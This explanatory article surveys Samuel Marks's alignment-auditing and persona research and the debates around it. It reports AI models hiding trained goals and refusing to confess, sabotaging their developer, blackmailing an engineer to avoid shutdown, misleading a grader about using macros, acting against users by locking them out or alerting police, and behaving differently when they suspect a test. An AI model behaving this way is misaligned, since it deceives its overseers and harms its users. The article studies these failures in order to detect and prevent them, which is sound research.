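- Its goal is malign, and it can state the goal but doesn't.
- Some of its bad behaviour comes from generalisation and not from direct training.
- The goal and the training resemble a realistic threat, a model that learns to please its graders.
- The game needs no artificial rules, such as a ban on reading the model's instructions. Auditors can use every technique they have and still lose.

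The same post describes several artificial features of the model. Its long and unusual training made it less coherent and stranger than a real product, in ways unrelated to its flaw, and no company would deploy it. The model is sometimes confused about its goal and treats a reward model as a component of a language model. The most serious problem is probably that its training documents more or less state the answer, so an auditor who finds one, or gets the model to recite one, immediately understands most of it.

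In the comments, Marks estimated that building the model took 8 to 12 months of full-time work by one person. About 30% of that went into developing the method of training on synthetic documents, and Marks thought another model of similar quality would now take 1.5 to 3 months.

### Auditing agents

Human auditors can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also vary in skill, and there are too few of them for reliable statistics. In July 2025, Marks, Bricken and colleagues replaced them with auditing agents, AI systems that audit models on their own using a given set of tools (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*).

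The researchers built three auditing agents. The first, an investigator, chats with the model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools. It identified the model's hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. Its main weakness was sticking with an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for concerning behaviour. It found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

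Interpretability and search of the training data were key to winning the hidden-objective game. But the interpretability tool, an SAE, helped only if its training data included the documents about the invented study, and the agents failed with an SAE trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are therefore concerned that the SAE may have been a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. The success rates are also uncertain because the researchers had only one game of this kind and used it both to improve the investigator and to test it.

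### A measure of progress

Marks considered the agents less important than researchers' new ability to give an agent a tool and measure how much more often it won. Most alignment researchers lack the numerical measures of progress that people working on model architectures or efficiency have. As a result, newcomers are unsure what to work on, a few prominent people set the direction, and researchers judge a project's success mainly by how others receive it. Marks proposed that an alignment auditing researcher's job is to build tools that make auditing agents more successful on a standard set of tests.

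One example was model diffing, which looks for differences between two versions of a model. Researchers usually check whether the differences they find look real. Under the proposal, they would give their tool to an agent and see whether it makes the agent more likely to discover, for instance, that a model trained on insecure code has become broadly misaligned.

Marks cautioned that agent success had "the right shape" for a progress measure but could not yet serve as one, because there was only one good test of open-ended auditing and outside researchers could not use it. (Anthropic released an open replication that December.) The tests would also have to change as AI systems changed, and some would need to use naturally occurring flaws, or researchers might develop techniques that work only on model organisms. Marks suggested checking whether an agent could find problems people had already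 discovered in released models, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, strongly disagreed. He thought great science produces new concepts, and that nobody can specify in advance which problems these will solve. In his view, if physicists after Galileo had organised their field around a number, they would have missed most of the later progress, because they could not have known which number mattered. He considered a bad metric worse than none because it leads people astray. Ngo wanted junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and thought their uncertainty about what to work on was appropriate in a confusing field.

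Marks agreed with the last point but replied that the post recommended one particular measure, not metrics in general. He also defended concrete problems as a way to validate insights, citing atomic physicists and their 1945 bomb. Marks said that if Ngo thought success in auditing games was a bad target, Ngo should explain why. Ngo had not done so, and his argument from the history of science applies to any concrete problem that researchers set in advance, whether or not they measure progress with a number. His argument is still a good reason to be suspicious of the first available measure.

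Fabien Roger, a colleague of Marks at Anthropic, thought that most of the difficulty and value lay in building good model organisms, and that agents added little. Researchers on the hidden-objective project had got a fairly good idea of which techniques worked by trying them directly. Roger also expected a technique to succeed almost always or almost never on a given model, so raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% would matter much less than finding a technique that clearly helps a lot. Marks agreed about the model organisms, but took gradual improvements more seriously than Roger did. Without agents, nobody could easily repeat an auditing game during a project.

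Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the proposal was reasonable but worried that the test models would differ too much from the ones that matter most. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so simply questioning them in many ways is effective, but Greenblatt did not expect this to work on the most worrying systems. A tool might also help an AI auditor by saving it work that a human would simply have done. Another commenter said that even finding every planted flaw would offer little assurance about an advanced system, which might exploit whatever the auditors cannot see.

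In January 2026, Anthropic ran an auditing game that came closer to a real audit. Its researchers trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code, usually only when Anthropic's own staff used them. A human auditor working with an auditing agent caught all three and did not wrongly flag either of two normal models. The game did not remove Greenblatt's worry, though, because nobody had trained the three models to hide their sabotage.

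### Fifty-six models with secrets

*AuditBench*, which Marks co-wrote, is the most direct attempt to carry out the proposal. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

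The training against confession was necessary. According to a March 2026 summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, before that training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. After the stricter method, the rates were about 2% and 1%, respectively.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of an investigation it gave ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. There were 16 runs for each model and set of tools. These are some of the average results:

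| Additional tool | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6 |
| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |

In text completion, the target model continues raw text instead of answering a user. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's answer. The helper model produces many varied prompts for these techniques and returns all the results to the agent. Honesty steering adds a direction for honesty to the target's activations.

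Interpretability tools did worse than the best behavioural ones. On models trained on documents and with the weaker method of discouraging confession, five tools that use activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stricter method, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. In one case SAEs appeared to help, but they still did worse than the best alternative, which is the comparison Marks considers fair. The agent identified a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without SAE features, in 8 with them, and in 15 with each of two behavioural tools that used a helper model.

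The benchmark results matched Roger's earlier objection that a technique's success would vary greatly between model organisms. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Researchers who had used only the easiest kind would have had far too much confidence in their tools, which is roughly the danger Ngo described. This is apparent because the benchmark included other kinds, so the result also supports Marks's view that a measure can be improved.

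The evidence favours Marks on the value of agents. Some tools revealed a hidden behaviour when researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent find it. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to follow false leads. In another case, the SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was directly relevant because the model cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Tests of the tools alone would not have revealed these failures. Some of the failures may reflect the limits of a small model, though, and a better auditor might use the same tools more effectively.

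None of the 56 models has a naturally occurring flaw, so Marks's request for tests on natural flaws remains largely unmet. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to implant the flaws leaves traces that may be easier to find than a problem that develops gradually.

### Turning activations into text

The tools in *AuditBench* that read activations often gave the agent long, noisy output. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Marks and colleagues introduced in May 2026, produce a description in ordinary language instead. An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation, h, and writes a text, z, of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

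loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that allow a more accurate reconstruction. The researchers report accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5, or 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

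This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly, so there is little sign of a hidden code. But later experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, found that the plausibility of the explanations depends heavily on the initial summaries. An NLA that started from entirely implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy, although 99.3% of what it wrote was implausible. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right.

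The explanations contain many false statements. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records included a source the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims that recur over several tokens were more often true. They could check this only for claims about the text, and it may not hold for claims about what the model is thinking. They use NLAs to generate hypotheses, then test these by other means.

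An NLA helped researchers work out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had answered an English prompt in Russian. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had concluded that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the responses in the original language.

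They also returned to the hidden-objective game, using an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had no knowledge of the earlier research. Neither the NLA nor the SAE had been trained on the documents about the invented study. The agent typically got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and found the behaviour described in the NLA's output as a known reward-model bias. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the concept that connects them.

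This is one of the better results for interpretability in Marks's work, because the NLA revealed something that a search of the available data could not. However, the NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so it had that model's knowledge of the invented study. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. The researchers had also widened the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, so the results are not comparable with those of 2025. When agents could search the pre-training documents alone, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit.

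### Models that suspect a test

Even with the best available tools, an auditor can be misled if the model recognises the audit and behaves differently. In October 2025 Tim Hua, Andrew Qin, Marks and Neel Nanda published *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code more often when it detected an evaluation than when it did not. They then shifted the trained model's activations using a direction for evaluation awareness computed from the original model, before this training. The steered model wrote code as if it were deployed, even when the prompt clearly indicated a test. Computing the direction from the model before training matters because auditors of a real model may not have a version whose awareness they understand. However, type hints are harmless, and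 a model that hides a dangerous goal might be harder to steer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without mentioning it, which steering doesn't show. They applied an NLA to 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any explanation indicated that the model thought it was being tested. In ordinary coding sessions, this happened in 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

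Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measurement moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. Making prompts more realistic also tended to lower it, though some of the differences were within the noise. The measurement is useful for comparing tests but doesn't give the true rate of evaluation awareness. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the measurement was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test, probably because the 50 tokens missed the relevant passage.

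An NLA also revealed unspoken reasoning about a grader. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts for longer code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's output contained none of that reasoning.

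## How Marks sees Claude and Anthropic's approach (2025–2026)

An alignment audit treats a language model as something that can have a goal, conceal it and suspect that it is being tested. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a theory of why describing models this way works as well as it does, and where it might fail. They aimed to name the idea, collect the evidence and work out what it implies for training. They don't claim the idea as their own, since several others had discussed it from 2022 onwards.

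### The Assistant as a character

In pre-training, a model learns to predict how documents continue. Many documents are by or about people, so good predictions require some representation of what those people believe and want. If Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, a plausible next sentence depends on David's ambition. The model thus learns to simulate characters, which Marks and colleagues call personas. These personas include real people, fictional people and fictional AIs.

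According to the theory, a chatbot is still continuing a document. The developer formats the conversation as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines. Post-training refines what sort of character the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the model itself, but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, just as readers attribute them to David.

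This leads to a rule for predicting the effects of training. Take a training example with prompt x and answer y, and ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version, training works like Bayesian updating:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) × P(c)

Here c is a possible character, P(c) is its weight before training, and ∝ means "in proportion to". Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, but it shows how the rule works.

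The rule mainly applies to emergent misalignment, in which models trained on insecure code also express desires to harm people or take over the world. Suppose the Assistant is at first 95% likely to be a conscientious programmer, who writes insecure code without being asked 1% of the time, and 5% likely to be a malicious one, who does so 60% of the time. One insecure answer then raises the probability of the malicious character from 5% to 76%, and a malicious character would do harm outside programming too.

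If the prompt asks for insecure code and both characters therefore write it 90% of the time, the answer no longer distinguishes them, and the probability stays at 5%. This is the idea behind inoculation prompting, which Marks presented on LessWrong in October 2025. Models trained on the same insecure code, but with prompts that request it, do not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, whereas praise for real bullying teaches bullying.

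The rule also covers a stranger result, in which models trained to use archaic bird names then gave the number of US states as 38. A person who uses those names probably lives in the 19th century. However, these results were already known, and with enough imagination one can find a character to explain almost any outcome. Inoculation prompting is better evidence because the code stays the same and only what it implies about the character changes.

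### Evidence from behaviour and from features

Some of the evidence is behaviour with no apparent source in post-training. When explaining why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In a test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is a stock goal in stories of AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged Claude to give this answer.

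Other evidence comes from inside the models. Sparse autoencoders trained on a model before post-training usually still work on it afterwards, which suggests that post-training reuses most of the existing features. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was more active in versions with emergent misalignment, and misaligned behaviour increased when the feature was strengthened and decreased when it was weakened. Lu and colleagues found a direction they call the Assistant Axis, with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful human professionals. This direction exists before post-training. Steering a model away from the Assistant end seems to make it "forget" that it is an AI.

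Marks and colleagues point out that this evidence may be biased. Features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those a model learns later, so researchers may mostly be finding the kind that supports the theory. Some features appear only after post-training, though they made up less than 1% of the total in one study.

Some behaviour is hard for the theory to explain because no human-like character would act that way. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Some nearly gibberish strings make models comply with harmful requests, although it is hard to imagine such strings persuading any character.

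Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the model's limitations as a writer. An author who believes that water boils at 50°C will create knowledgeable characters who say so, and the mistake reveals nothing about the characters. This is convincing for arithmetic, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any inhuman behaviour could count as bad writing. They do say that text in the Assistant's lines would count against the theory if it served some purpose other than portraying the Assistant, like coded messages that an author hides in a novel's dialogue.

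### Whether anything else has goals

If the Assistant is the only source of goals, developers can align an AI by making sure that this one character has good intentions. Marks and colleagues don't know whether it is. At one extreme, the model is the shoggoth of popular imagery, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off to pursue its own goals. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

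They also describe an intermediate possibility, a simple mechanism that selects which character to play. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a knowledgeable character who lies. Or, whenever the subject comes up, it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the model would mislead users even though none of its characters was lying, and an auditor who looked only for a dishonest character would miss it.

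One experiment suggests that post-training affects more than what the Assistant says. Researchers wrote a user message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and had the model continue the user's text by writing how the coin landed. Heads meant a probability problem, a kind of task the model prefers, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it generally favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while the same model before post-training was typically close to 50–50. The model itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes.

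Post-trained models show few signs of coherent goals outside conversations, which is evidence against the shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming notebook file. Marks and colleagues conclude that none of this evidence settles the question.

The answer could also change. Networks that start from random values have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning, so goal-directed behaviour can develop without any characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues expect language models to reuse characters because this is an easier way to fit the training data, but more post-training gives them more opportunity to learn something else. Their impression, which is not based on a measurement, is that the theory did not become less accurate during 2025, when post-training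 grew substantially.

### Better role models

Under the theory, developers should consider what each answer they reward implies about the Assistant. If a model must keep its instructions confidential, training it to say that it can't reveal them is better than training it to say that it doesn't know them, which rewards lying. Training it to deny having emotions could produce a character that hides them. Marks and colleagues also recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, because a character that believes people have mistreated it might take revenge.

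Marks and colleagues also want better role models in the training data, because the Assistant is an AI and many fictional AIs resemble HAL 9000 or the Terminator. Developers could add stories about AIs that behave admirably, especially ones with traits that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off. They cite one direct test, in which Tice and colleagues found that adding more descriptions of bad AI behaviour to the pre-training data made the assistant behave worse, and adding more descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better.

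*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which Marks co-wrote, tested related methods on a known failure. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that this happened mainly because the safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so a model that had to act by itself with tools relied on what it had learned in pre-training about AIs in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

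They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens (millions) | Misaligned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 | 15 |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 | 3 |
| The same, with more data | 85 | 1 |
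| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

Examples of good behaviour alone did little, even though they closely resembled the test. To get answers with more ethical reasoning, the researchers added instructions about values during generation and removed them before training. The advice data was the most efficient. It was also the least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. Its quality depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%.

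The study's appendix reports that placing an instruction to be ruthless before very well-behaved answers during training reduced misalignment further, which fits the persona theory particularly well. This is inoculation prompting in reverse, since good behaviour is stronger evidence of good character when the prompt encourages bad behaviour.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of them written about the test scenarios. A large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The first test of the stories used a baseline with no additional documents, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the stories' content. Many of the later stories portrayed an AI with good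 "mental health", such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism well, but Kutasov and colleagues admit that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked.

After this training, models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". This complicates the idea that a model simply becomes the character it has read about.

The study also shows why a good score can mislead. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. Anthropic has used the broader methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the tests. It made other improvements at the same time, so the results can't be credited to these methods alone.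 The researchers do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

### When Claude acts against its users

The persona theory creates a difficulty when good character and obedience conflict. In 2025 tests, Claude 4 sometimes took drastic action against users doing something seriously wrong, such as fabricating drug trial data to hide deaths. If it had the necessary tools and an instruction such as "take initiative", it might lock users out of their systems or email the media and the police. Marks wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had not intentionally trained this behaviour, and that it appeared only in artificial tests that gave Claude the means to act this way.

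One commenter admired the behaviour because it suggested that the model cared about the world. Marks thought this might be right if developers could reliably align AI systems of any capability, since an AI should then act as a wise and moral person would. Because they can't, he thought it plausible that an AI should above all act openly and be extremely cautious about anything that takes power away from people. An AI with slightly wrong values might otherwise hide them, or act on them in ways that people couldn't reverse. Ryan Greenblatt argued more firmly that AIs may refuse but should never try to subvert their users, because tolerating subversion would make early signs of dangerous misalignment easier to miss.

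Marks also raised an objection to this view. If Claude believes that reporting a crime is right and Anthropic trains it not to, Claude may come to regard itself as a less moral character in general. A participant in the discussion doubted that this would matter much for highly capable AIs, because developers could explain their reasons, or the AI could work them out. Marks replied that an explanation helps only if the AI agrees with it, and no explanation would make "always obey the company's chief executive" seem moral. People in armies and companies who follow orders they dislike often feel conflicted about whether they are good people. Marks allowed that the safest AIs may not be the ones that consider themselves most moral.

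### The exchange with Richard Ngo

Richard Ngo, who had objected to Marks's plan for measuring progress in auditing, later made a broader case against safety work at AI companies. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to accelerate AI. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Paul Christiano and other safety researchers developed it at OpenAI. Ngo thinks it was important in making ChatGPT usable, and that ChatGPT brought many billions of dollars into the field. He also thinks these researchers could always find a reason why work that brought money, prestige or influence was good for safety.

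Marks replied in the comments as the lead of Anthropic's scalable oversight team. (Scalable oversight means supervising AI on work that people can't easily check.) Marks would have made the same choices as Christiano, and accepted that if those choices had made things worse, it would be a reason to change course. But Marks did not think Ngo had shown this. Marks argued that today's AIs could do much more damage than they do, and mostly refrain. They also reason in text that people can read, and can help with tasks that have no clear score, such as investigating an incident. Ngo replied that most of this was luck, and that nobody can reliably calculate what would have happened otherwise. He cared more about whether people's reasoning had been honest.

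Marks's case for continuing rests on a plan in which each generation of AI helps make the next one safe. For every generation N, two conditions must hold:

1. AI-N does not successfully take over.
2. AI-N is useful enough to help ensure that both conditions hold for the next generation. It must be capable of the work and must not sabotage it.

The first condition holds now because AIs are incapable of taking over. Later it will depend on security, safeguards and whether the AIs have any interest in taking over. The plan also fails if any step fails. If each of ten generations had an independent 95% chance of meeting the conditions, the chance that all ten would meet them would be about 60%.

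Ngo objected that developers can't reliably tell how close they are to a takeover, so they could believe the plan was working until it failed. He suggested a stricter condition, that an AI should not gain more power for itself than people gain from using it. He compared the developers to a British governor of India, who is vastly outnumbered and stays in control only while the population is divided. This led him to criticize Anthropic's reliance on character. If every copy of Claude has the same strong persona, he argued, the copies may cooperate much more reliably than other models would, so their failures would be more extreme and harder to detect. Marks's next comment addressed a different part of Ngo's argument.

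Ngo also compared the AI race to the years before the First World War, when each country's decisions seemed reasonable to its own leaders. Marks thought the comparison applied mainly to people trying to help their preferred side win. He was less sure that it applied to medics or, more contentiously, to engineers who make weapons more precise to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes their army more effective. Ngo thought the engineer example described Marks's position well. He added that precise weapons might attract huge investment and draw more well-meaning people into making them.

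Marks proposed a test to show that the goal was not to give Anthropic an advantage, which was to ask whether you would be happy for every AI developer to have your research. Marks would be, but admitted to publishing less than before, which was "maybe a bad sign". Some of the unpublished work was routine, and some involved Anthropic's confidential training methods. Some also made models more commercially valuable, so publishing it would have meant a dispute with colleagues who wanted to win the commercial race or feared accelerating competitors. Withholding commercially valuable research gives Anthropic an advantage, whatever Marks intended. Ngo thought the difficulty was closely related to the problem with Marks's whole approach. Requiring AI companies to devote substantial computing power to research that they publish, one of Marks's favourite policy proposals, would help with this.

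Another commenter argued that companies will solve the obvious safety problems anyway, because they need to sell their products. The commenter thought that solving these sooner gains little, and that safety researchers would do better to work on problems that companies can't yet see. Marks partly agreed about work on commercial models, saying that companies can often reassign other staff to do it, but thought that many safety researchers should spend some time on it to learn how real systems behave and how to introduce safeguards quickly.

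### Advice on careers

Marks thinks it very unlikely that accelerating the AI developer they prefer is the best option for people who want to improve the world. Marks recommends safety teams at AI developers, the government AI institutes in the United States and Britain, and independent organisations such as METR, Redwood Research and Transluce. Marks also thinks some members of company safety teams should perhaps move to those outside organisations.

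Marks also doubts that safety-minded people should join a company to gain political influence inside it. Marks's reasons are that employees will lose influence as AI does more of the research, and that many people working on capabilities at Anthropic already care about safety. In Marks's experience, Anthropic's leaders have generally been reasonable when safety staff asked for things, and have responded to good arguments, so Marks thinks better evidence about risks would achieve more than greater pressure. Marks added that if the leaders had only pretended to be reasonable, "they'll likely trick you too".

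Marks warned that staff at AI developers may mislead people who are considering a job there, by choosing favourable evidence or exaggerating how much good the company or the job would do. Marks suggested discussing the decision with thoughtful people who don't work at an AI developer. The same caution applies to Marks's praise of Anthropic's leaders, because Marks works for Anthropic and gave no examples that an outsider could check.
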